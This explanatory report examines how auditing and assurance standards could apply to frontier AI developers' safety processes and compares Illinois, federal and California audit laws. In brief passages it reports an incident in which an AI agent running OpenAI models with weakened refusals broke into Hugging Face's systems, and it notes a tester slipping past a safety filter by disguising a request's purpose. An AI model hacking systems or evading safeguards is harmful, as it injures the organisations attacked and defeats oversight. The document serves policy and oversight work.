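# Applying Professional Auditing Standards to the Safety Processes of AI Developers

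## What is an audit, and what is there to audit at an AI developer?

An audit is an independent examination of a stated subject against stated criteria, and it ends in a report that others rely on. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's financial statements, but auditors also examine government programmes, computer security and compliance with the law. In 2026 legislators extended auditing to the largest AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois, for example, requires outside audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy. These audits respond to the concern that a model might cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack vital computer systems, or by acting harmfully outside its developer's control.

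### The parts of an audit

Accountants treat an audit as one type of assurance engagement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, contains the usual definition. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence and expresses a conclusion meant to give other people more confidence in the result of evaluating a subject against criteria. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) lists five elements that every such engagement must have: a relationship among three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report.

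Suppose a bakery company asks a bank for a loan, and its managers prepare accounts showing $2 million of flour and other stock. The managers are the responsible party, the bank is the intended user of the report, and an accounting firm is the auditor. The subject matter is the company's financial position. The criteria are the accounting rules, under which stock is recorded at roughly the lower of its cost and what it would sell for. To gather evidence, the auditor watches the warehouse count, compares a sample of entries with suppliers' invoices and inspects some of the sacks. She finds that $300,000 worth of flour has gone mouldy, so the accounts overstate the stock's value even though the count was right. If the error is big enough to change the bank's decision, it is material, and the managers must correct it or the auditor must object in her report.

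Once they correct it, she can give a favourable opinion. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, that opinion concerns whether the statements are fair "in all material respects" under the applicable accounting rules. The bank cannot conclude from it that the bakery is well run or will repay the loan.

The three parties need not be three organisations. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, a report needs at least one intended user besides the responsible party, but that user can be the company's own board, with the managers as the responsible party. Either the responsible party or the auditor can do the measuring. The bakery's managers valued the stock and the auditor checked their valuation. In what the Malaysian Institute of Accountants calls a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring and reports the result. At an AI developer, the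 auditor would check the company's test of a model in the first case and test the model directly in the second.

Under these definitions, audits can cover more than finances. GAO names systems and processes, corporate governance and compliance with laws among the possible subjects. ICAEW asks that the subject be identifiable, that different people can measure it consistently against the criteria, and that an auditor can gather evidence about it. The criteria must also be complete and neutral, among other things. A developer's safety process can plainly be a subject in this sense, but it is much less clear whether every part of it can be measured consistently.

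### What a developer does about catastrophic risk

The process starts from a safety framework, the developer's published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy in February, it described the policy as voluntary. Such frameworks have nevertheless acquired legal weight. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, counts them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

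The core of a framework is the developer's promise to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing (the capability threshold). According to GovAI, Anthropic's first version matched each capability level with a set of mitigations, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts the dangers into three "Tracked Categories", one of which covers biological and chemical capabilities. These rules change often. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI also plans to rewrite its rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An auditor would therefore first have to establish which version was in force on the day in question.

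Auditors can also audit model evaluations, which test whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes a method for evaluating whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Experts first identify the steps that stop most people who try to make them. Evaluators then test whether the model can help with those steps, for instance by asking it questions about laboratory protocols.

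If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that block dangerous answers, and monitor accounts for misuse. It then tests whether these safeguards work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The superseded May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how the two stages connect. Either the model was far enough below the thresholds for the ordinary safeguards to be enough, or it had passed one and the company had put the stricter safeguards in place.

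All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief with a copy could run the model without filters or monitoring, and could train away its refusals. Protecting the weights is ordinary information security, including access controls, staff vetting and intrusion detection, and is probably the part of the process that existing auditors would find most familiar.

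The developer then decides whether to deploy the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. As OpenAI explained when it updated the framework in April 2025, the group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Because the leadership makes the decision, a record of the group's advice doesn't establish what was decided.

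Public release is only one of the decisions that matter. A developer can use a model internally long before customers see it, and can accidentally do harm with it. OpenAI tied its monitoring and containment work to every stage of training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the dangers of developing and testing models internally. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

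OpenAI wrote that two developments had made the work on monitoring and containment more urgent. One was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. The other was a security incident. Incident reporting is also part of the process. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible, including one it had not released, all of them running with weakened refusals on hacking. It said it would take its completed review to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. Because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, an auditor of incident reporting would want to know what OpenAI's own monitoring had detected, and when.

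Finally, named people are responsible for the process. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, and the May 2025 version also provided for staff to report breaches anonymously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 8, covers regular risk reports, governance and external review, including how to select the reviewers and what access to give them. Whether external review of this kind amounts to an audit depends on whether it has the five elements.

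In audit terms, the developer is the responsible party, and the intended users might be its board, a regulator, its customers or the public. The developer measures its own models, much as the bakery's managers measure their own stock. But where no outside standard exists, the developer also writes the criteria, whereas the bakery's managers do not write the accounting rules.

### One promise, five questions

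People use the word "audit" for at least five activities. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for biological-weapons uplift before release. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model's help than with a search engine and textbooks.

| Activity | Question it asks about the promise | A possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | How much does this model help someone who is trying to make a biological weapon? | Novices with the model planned the work better than novices with a search engine |
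| Red-teaming | Can a determined person get that help in spite of the safeguards? | A tester got past the filter by disguising the purpose of the request |
| Audit of compliance | Did the developer run the promised test, on this model, before release? | The test ran on time, but on an earlier version of the model |
| Assessment of adequacy | Would the promised test reveal a dangerous model, and would the planned response be enough? | The test covers textbook knowledge and omits the practical steps where most people fail |
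| Certification | Does the developer's testing meet a published standard, so that others can rely on a certificate? | The certifier grants a certificate for one year |

The first two activities examine the model and its safeguards. Their results can serve as evidence in an audit, but a test score alone is not an audit, since it may have no agreed criteria or outside reader. Red-teaming can prove a weakness but not the absence of one, because a failed attack shows only that these testers did not succeed in the time they had. Some outside testing is closer to consulting, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants expressly excludes from assurance engagements. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes assessors who design specialised tests for a developer or provide extra staff at busy periods.

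*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole organisation, including internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. Examining only the model can lead to what the paper calls "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model might score low on the biology questions when tested alone but do much better in a product that lets it search the scientific literature. The paper uses terms somewhat differently from the table. "Evaluation" covers the study of organisations as well as models, and "verification" means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit in the paper's sense includes both, with deep access to non-public information.

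The most important distinction is between compliance and adequacy. To assess compliance, the auditor checks the facts against the developer's own promise. A developer can therefore pass with a worthless test, or fail despite having a harmless model because it ran a good test on the wrong version. To assess adequacy, the auditor needs a criterion other than the promise, because the question is whether the promise itself is sufficient.

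Government auditors already do both kinds of work. GAO's objectives for performance audits, which assess public programmes, include checking whether a programme complies with laws and contracts, whether it achieves its goals, and whether its performance measures are valid. The last two objectives are close to what a reviewer of the biology test would have to determine. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such a reviewer checks whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, and whether the test is so easy that it gives no warning or so hard that it misses a real danger. The Forum concedes that a review of the design cannot catch mistakes made in running the test, so somebody has to run the test again to find them.

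Sources disagree about who should choose the question an audit answers. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's. The Forum speaks for the developers, so its account is good evidence of what they do but weaker evidence of whether that is enough.

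Certification gives a yes-or-no result and works only where there is a published standard to certify against. The Frontier Model Forum notes the lack of technical standards for evaluating dangerous capabilities. A certificate can also quickly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold.

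### Independence, qualifications and evidence

Auditing standards deal mainly with the auditor's independence, the auditor's qualifications and the evidence behind the conclusion, and contain nothing about pathogens or neural networks. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, is one example. It applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025.

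GAO's *Independence* distinguishes independence of mind, which is freedom from influences that compromise judgment, from independence in appearance, which is the absence of circumstances that would make a reasonable and informed outsider doubt the auditor's independence. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme, who should not audit that programme. At an AI developer, a firm that designed the biology test and later audited it would be reviewing its own work.

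GAO's *Competence* requires the team as a whole to have the necessary competence before the work begins. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants distinguishes skill in assurance from expertise in the subject, and allows the practitioner to use an expert from another field. Auditing the biology promise would require both assurance skill, to trace an approval through the company's records, and expertise in biology, to judge whether the laboratory questions are any good.

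Finally, audit evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test before release by comparing computer logs with the release date, much as the bakery's auditor compares entries with invoices. She has no equally solid evidence for checking whether a low score means the model is safe. Test results are also harder to reproduce than a count of flour sacks. Two people who run the same test on the same model may get different results because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, results can shift with small changes in the wording of a question or in the model's settings.

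## Which laws call for these audits, and what standards do they name?

Illinois was the first American state to require AI developers to hire outside auditors for their safety processes. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate the largest developers, but the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", as Latham & Watkins noted in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California has since passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires AI developers to hire them. A bill in Congress would override the state laws and create two federal reviews, one of compliance and one of adequacy.

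### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), though Latham & Watkins gives the date as July 7. The law covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It addresses catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

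The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short period of conduct to examine. The company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report could appear well into 2028 or later.

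The Illinois Act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accountancy, "generally accepted auditing standards" ordinarily means the AICPA's rules for auditing the financial statements of companies that the securities regulator does not oversee, and these rules are poorly suited to testing an AI model. The Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase, name a body whose standards count, or assign an agency to write them. The first auditors will have to decide what it covers, and the state's Attorney General may later disagree with them. That risk falls mainly on the developer, because the Act penalises a developer that fails to obtain the required audit but sets no penalty for an auditor who does it badly.

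The rule on competence is also loose. The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it does not require a licence or professional qualification. An accounting firm that has hired model-safety researchers could qualify, and perhaps so could a research organisation that has learned to audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

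The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The Act mentions materials but not staff or computer systems. An auditor who wanted to interview the people who ran a biology test, or query the model herself, would have to argue that the right to materials extends that far or negotiate for that access.

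In her report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. She must disclose who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, how they did it, and what kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the results. The Act does not expressly require her to list what the developer withheld.

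Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify them. When state officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them to a version "with redactions". Nobody outside the company and the audit firm has an express right to the unredacted report.

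### What counts as compliance in Illinois

The Illinois statute requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which is section 10. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and the regular summaries of risk from internal use. An auditor would not have to check compliance with the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (section 15) or the protections for whistleblowers (section 20), unless the developer had repeated those promises in its framework. Law firms have described the audit more broadly than the text supports. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with the Act's obligations, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to an examination of model risks and mitigations.

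Section 10 also provides little basis for judging adequacy. A developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights. One of the ten is how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The auditor can check that the review took place, but the statute sets no minimum for deciding whether the mitigations were adequate.

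Section 10 may nevertheless lead the auditor into questions of substance. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Suppose a developer publicly claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. On a literal reading, an audit of compliance with section 10 covers whether that claim is false or misleading, and the auditor cannot settle this without considering how good the test behind the claim was. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances", but deciding whether a claim was reasonable also requires some judgment about the evidence for it.

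Only the Attorney General can bring a case. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to a developer that breaks its own framework as well as to one that skips the audit. A published finding of a material deviation could therefore become evidence against the company that paid for the audit.

### Two reviews in the federal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would separate the question of compliance from the question of adequacy, which Illinois does not clearly do. The text dated July 22, 2026 provides for a yearly audit of compliance in section 4(c) and a continuing assessment of adequacy in section 5.

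The compliance audit would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Most of its terms follow the Illinois wording closely, including those on competence, financial interests and fees. The auditor would have a stronger right of access, covering "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, and would judge compliance with the developer's own framework. An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would help keep developers from promising too little.

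The wording differs most on the auditing standard. The federal bill uses "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" instead of "generally accepted auditing standards". It makes a similar substitution in the rules on what a framework should incorporate, where Illinois refers to national and international standards. The change may therefore reflect a general reluctance to write "standards" into the bill more than a considered view about auditing. An auditor under the federal bill would have a wider choice of methods, and a critic would find it harder to show that she had chosen wrongly.

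Section 5 would apply only to "very large" developers, with three-year revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending. Each would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

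This criterion does not depend on the developer's promises, so it makes an assessment of adequacy possible in principle, but it is hard to apply. Suppose an IVO reads it as a comparison of expected values and considers a disaster that would cost $10 billion. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and almost any commercially successful model would pass. At 1 in 10, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and many would fail. Two competent assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about a probability that neither could measure. The bill also does not specify how to count benefits or whether they include the developer's profits.

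The bill does not name an existing standard. An organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan containing its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Commerce official would have to find every element adequate before granting the licence. Federal regulations would add minimum requirements for assessments. The official would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the criterion. The second ground would not apply if the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended fix.

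IVOs would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limit on their access. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. This resembles Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit findings should expire when their assumptions no longer hold. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend use of the model.

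Congress could end the Illinois audits soon after they start, or prevent them from starting. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a federal bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers, including third-party auditing. The summary lists the Illinois, California and New York laws as examples of its targets. The Illinois Act already allows a developer to comply by meeting a designated federal law, provided that law requires equivalent independent audits.

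### California's rules for auditors

CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary class of expert assessors.

From 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's compliance with SB-53 would probably qualify, but the developer is not required to commission one.

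Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the system or model, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that there are none. Each auditor must tell the state which standards it applies, and the law's examples range from those of the International Organization for Standardization to those of professional accountancy bodies. An auditor may not evaluate its own work. Unlike in Illinois, the ordinary audit report must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access.

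Under California's law, licensed accountants can instead meet the requirements on independence and report contents by following the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards, as applicable, and covering the required subjects. Attestation standards govern an accountant's work on matters other than historical financial statements, so they are a different part of the profession's rules from the one the Illinois phrase usually refers to.

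SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to act on the selection and regulation of IVOs by January 1, 2028. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes IVOs as bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and report their findings to the legislature. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called the framework "voluntary" in a press release from his office. He also called it the first such law in the nation, which is doubtful because Virginia enacted a framework for IVOs in April, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026).

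Legislators considerably weakened SB 813 before passing it. One early version would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the June 2026 version, which would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety. The enacted law has no commission, only the agency and its working groups.

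| Instrument | Companies covered | What the reviewer judges | Standard named | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Compliance with section 10 of the Act; internal controls | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) (bill) | Frontier developers with three-year revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Compliance with the developer's own framework; internal controls | "Generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" | Yes, if enacted |
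| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | Frontier developers with three-year revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations | The IVO's approved plan, plus federal minimum requirements | Yes, if enacted |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Any that commission a covered audit | Controls needed for compliance with state law | "Widely recognized industry standards", if available; AICPA attestation standards for accountants | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
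| California SB 813 (law) | Any that choose to use an IVO | Risks of an AI system or model | None yet; working groups will help identify them | No |
| New York RAISE Act and California SB-53 (laws) | None for audit purposes | No outside audit | None for audits | No |

### Do the standards exist?

Industry groups object that legislators have required auditors to follow standards that nobody has written. According to the blog Anintent, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, testified that SB 315 creates "an impossible compliance burden" because frontier model safety has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against an earlier draft of AB 1405. Citizen Portal reported that the Chamber's Laura Bennett called the bill "premature" at a hearing because the field lacked objective standards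 and any professional framework for evaluating auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust".

Supporters mostly answered that outside scrutiny is worth starting before the standards are complete. At the same hearing, the chief executive of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on, and called AB 1405 "a good first step". In his statement to the Assembly committee, McNerney proposed that independent experts and academics write the missing standards and adapt them as the technology changed.

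The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quotes Anthropic's 2024 argument that it was not obvious which standards would be appropriate, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype of the testing regime and see what happened. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing and auditing, with power to block a model's release. The company had still not claimed that the standards were finished. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, a qualified evaluator would review the developer's risk report for analytical rigour and say whether they disagreed with the main claims.

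NetChoice's objection is too broad as applied to Illinois, because the Act does not require a certified auditor and the lack of certification therefore does not make compliance impossible. Auditors can also apply their long-established rules on independence, evidence and reporting to many of the promises in a framework. For example, an auditor needs no new science to find that a developer released a model before testing it.

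The objection is much stronger where the auditor must judge the test itself. The comparison with financial statements does not help here, because those have accounting rules, while tests for dangerous capabilities still lack technical standards, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes. The final version of AB 1405 also only partly resolves Bennett's worry about uneven quality. The accountants' route provides rules for conducting an engagement, but not for deciding whether a biology test is any good.

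California's working groups may eventually help with that. But the state's deadline for acting on IVOs is January 1, 2028, the same day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first auditors in Illinois may have to choose their methods before California has identified any.

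## Which existing auditing standards could apply?

The first Illinois auditors will probably have to borrow from standards written for other purposes. Accountancy bodies, a securities regulator, international standard-setters and the US government have all published standards that could apply. These differ in the subjects they cover, who may use them and the kind of conclusion the auditor gives.

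### Standards for financial audits

"Generally accepted auditing standards" (GAAS) is an old term with a settled meaning among accountants. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, still hosts an AICPA text from the early 2000s that defines GAAS as ten short standards on the auditor's qualities, fieldwork and report. The AICPA has since replaced the ten with a much longer set. Section AU-C 200 covers the new set's scope and authority, according to O'Reilly's *AU-C 200 Overall Objectives of the Independent Auditor*.

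Generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) apply to historical financial statements, as the accounting firm CRI points out, so an auditor who took the Illinois phrase literally would follow rules for checking the developer's revenue. The general duties in GAAS, such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence, would be easy to apply to safety processes, but every other candidate standard includes them too.

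GAAS extends slightly beyond financial statements. Section AU-C 935 covers compliance audits, in which the auditor checks whether an organisation followed the rules of a government programme. This is the best argument that GAAS itself could be used to audit compliance with a legal duty, but it is weak because the section depends on a government programme whose rules someone else has already written.

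The PCAOB's standard AS 2201 is closer to part of what Illinois wants. Registered accounting firms use it to audit a listed company's internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors out of the accounts. The auditor considers whether each important control is well designed and whether people operate it as designed. If a developer required its head of safety to sign a form before each model release, an auditor using this method would ask whether the form, properly used, would catch a missing biology test. She would then check whether the form was signed for every release that year and whether the signer had seen the test results.

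The threshold for failure is difficult to adapt to AI developers. Under AS 2201, a "material weakness" exists if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error in the accounts, and an auditor who finds even one must conclude that the controls are ineffective. An auditor of an AI developer would have to invent a counterpart, perhaps a reasonable possibility that the company would release a model above a capability threshold without the promised safeguards. A developer could then fail in a year when every model it released was harmless. That seems right for an audit of controls, but it is a stricter test than whether the developer "substantially complied", so an Illinois auditor would need to keep the two conclusions separate.

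### Attestation standards

A safety process falls well within the scope of the AICPA's attestation standards, which cover subjects other than historical financial accounts. However, the person applying them must be an accountant, since the older text in the PCAOB's *AT Section 101* applies to certified public accountants in public practice.

Accountants can do three kinds of attestation work. In an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance, the same high level as in an audit of accounts, and gives an opinion. In a review, she does less work and gives limited assurance, reporting only whether she became aware of a material problem. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, she carries out specified steps and reports what she found, without giving an opinion. For the biology promise, such a report might read: "We compared the test date with the release date for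 12 models. In 11 cases the test came first." Readers must decide whether those were the right steps and whether 11 out of 12 is good enough.

Only the examination fits the Illinois Act well. The Act requires the auditor to report on internal control and on compliance with laws, and the 2024 text of GAO's Yellow Book, as reproduced by Deschutes County, Oregon (2024), rules out using a review for either. The Act also requires a statement on whether the developer substantially complied, which agreed-upon procedures can't provide because their reports contain no conclusion. The procedures could still be useful as a voluntary rehearsal in 2027.

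In the older form of examination, the company gives the auditor a written assertion, according to MNCPA, the Minnesota accountants' society. For example, the company might assert that it followed its framework throughout 2028. AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) added a direct form, which doesn't require an assertion. The company must still acknowledge responsibility for the subject matter, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020).

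CPA Practice Advisor recommends direct examinations for new and complex subjects because many companies lack the expertise to evaluate themselves. But an AI developer usually knows far more about testing its models than the accountant does. It might still prefer a direct examination for legal reasons. A written assertion of full compliance could become a false statement if the auditor found otherwise, so the developer's lawyers may not want it to make one. That risk is also why the assertion is valuable to readers, since it commits a named company to a claim.

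Under PCAOB's *AT Section 601*, an accountant may accept an attestation job only if she has reason to believe that the criteria are suitable and available to the report's users. A developer that published its framework but redacted the numerical thresholds might not meet the availability requirement, because readers could not see what the auditor had measured against.

The most familiar attestation product in the technology industry is the SOC 2 report, an examination of a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. Accountants assess the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA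 has proposed revising these criteria. A Type 2 report could provide good evidence about who had access to a developer's model weights, but almost none about biological risk. Even the processing integrity category is about whether a system processes data completely and accurately, which a model could do while giving accurate instructions for growing a pathogen.

The attestation rules may change before the first Illinois audit. In February 2026 the AICPA's standards board voted to seek comment on an update covering sustainability and other emerging areas, with at least 120 days for replies (AICPA, 2026). *AICPA proposes updates to attestation standards* (2026), from the Wisconsin accountants' institute (WICPA), lists digital assets, cybersecurity and governance as examples of growing demand, but not AI. The proposed standard has a separate part for sustainability reports, according to RSM's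 *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*, so AI developers would come under the general rules. The profession wants the work, and *A new frontier* in the Journal of Accountancy argues that AI has a trust problem that accountants have the credibility and skills to address, though the profession's own magazine can be expected to take that view.

### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

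Reasonable assurance leads to a positive statement, such as "In our opinion, the company complied, in all material respects, with its safety framework during 2028." Limited assurance leads to a negative one, such as "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the company did not comply." The two can sound similar to an outsider, but an auditor could make the second statement after only asking a few managers some questions and hearing nothing alarming. The Illinois General Assembly did not specify a level of assurance, but the Act's wording fits reasonable assurance better because the auditor must state whether the developer complied.

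In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor can give four kinds of opinion. The choice depends on whether she found a material problem or lacked the evidence to rule one out, and on whether the problem is confined to one area or pervasive. The wording below is illustrative.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Possible wording for a safety process |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | She has enough evidence and knows of no material deviation | "In our opinion, the company complied, in all material respects, with its safety framework during 2028." |
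| Qualified | She found a material but confined deviation, or lacked evidence on one confined matter | "In our opinion, except that the company released one model without the promised biology test, it complied, in all material respects, with its safety framework during 2028." |
| Adverse | She found deviations that are material and pervasive | "In our opinion, because the company released four of its five models without the promised tests, it did not comply with its safety framework during 2028." |
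| Disclaimer | She lacked evidence, and the possible effects are pervasive | "Because the company did not give us its test records, we do not express an opinion on whether it complied with its safety framework during 2028." |

Accountants used to financial audits may misjudge which problems are "confined" at an AI developer. An error in one small subsidiary's accounts usually leaves the rest of the accounts reliable, but one model released without safeguards could account for most of a developer's catastrophic risk for the year, even if the company handled its other eleven models perfectly. An auditor who counted deviations would then issue a qualified opinion when an adverse one was warranted.

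A qualified opinion also doesn't fully meet the Illinois Act's requirement that the auditor report whether the developer substantially complied. If the auditor concludes that the developer complied except for one model, she would still have to state whether that amounts to substantial compliance. A disclaimer of opinion leaves the question unanswered, so a developer that received one might not have obtained the audit the Act requires.

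Under PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an archived standard on examining internal control, a practitioner was normally expected to withdraw if the company responsible for the controls refused to make a written assertion. But if a law required the examination, she was to stay and disclaim an opinion, unless she had evidence that justified an adverse one. A similar rule in Illinois would prevent an uncooperative developer from getting rid of its auditor without a public record.

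### International and ISO standards

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes ISAE 3000, the closest international equivalent of the AICPA's attestation standards. It allows either limited or reasonable assurance, and a safety process is well within its scope. Its main users are accountants, but others may claim to follow it if they observe ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own. In practice, this requirement is hard for a small research group to meet. If a developer operates in several countries, foreign regulators might find a report under ISAE 3000 easier to use than one under American rules.

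The IAASB went further with ISSA 5000, its standard for assurance on sustainability reports, which applies to reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The board wrote it for both accountants and non-accountants, because engineers and environmental consultants already did much of this work. The standard covers sustainability information, so an AI auditor couldn't sensibly cite it for a biology test. It is useful as a precedent because the IAASB adapted general assurance rules to a technical subject with unsettled measurements and let specialists in that subject use them on equal terms with accountants.

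Certification bodies follow a separate set of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for organisations that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. The certifier checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001, including whether it has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them regularly and corrects its mistakes. A company that passes gets a certificate, usually valid for three years with yearly checks.

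Certifiers don't need an accountant's licence, and the rules on their conduct are detailed and mature. But under a management-system standard, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could hold the same certificate with very different thresholds for biological risk. A certificate also doesn't establish compliance with section 10 of the Illinois Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains different requirements. An auditor could still use the certifier's records as evidence about governance.

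### Government auditing standards

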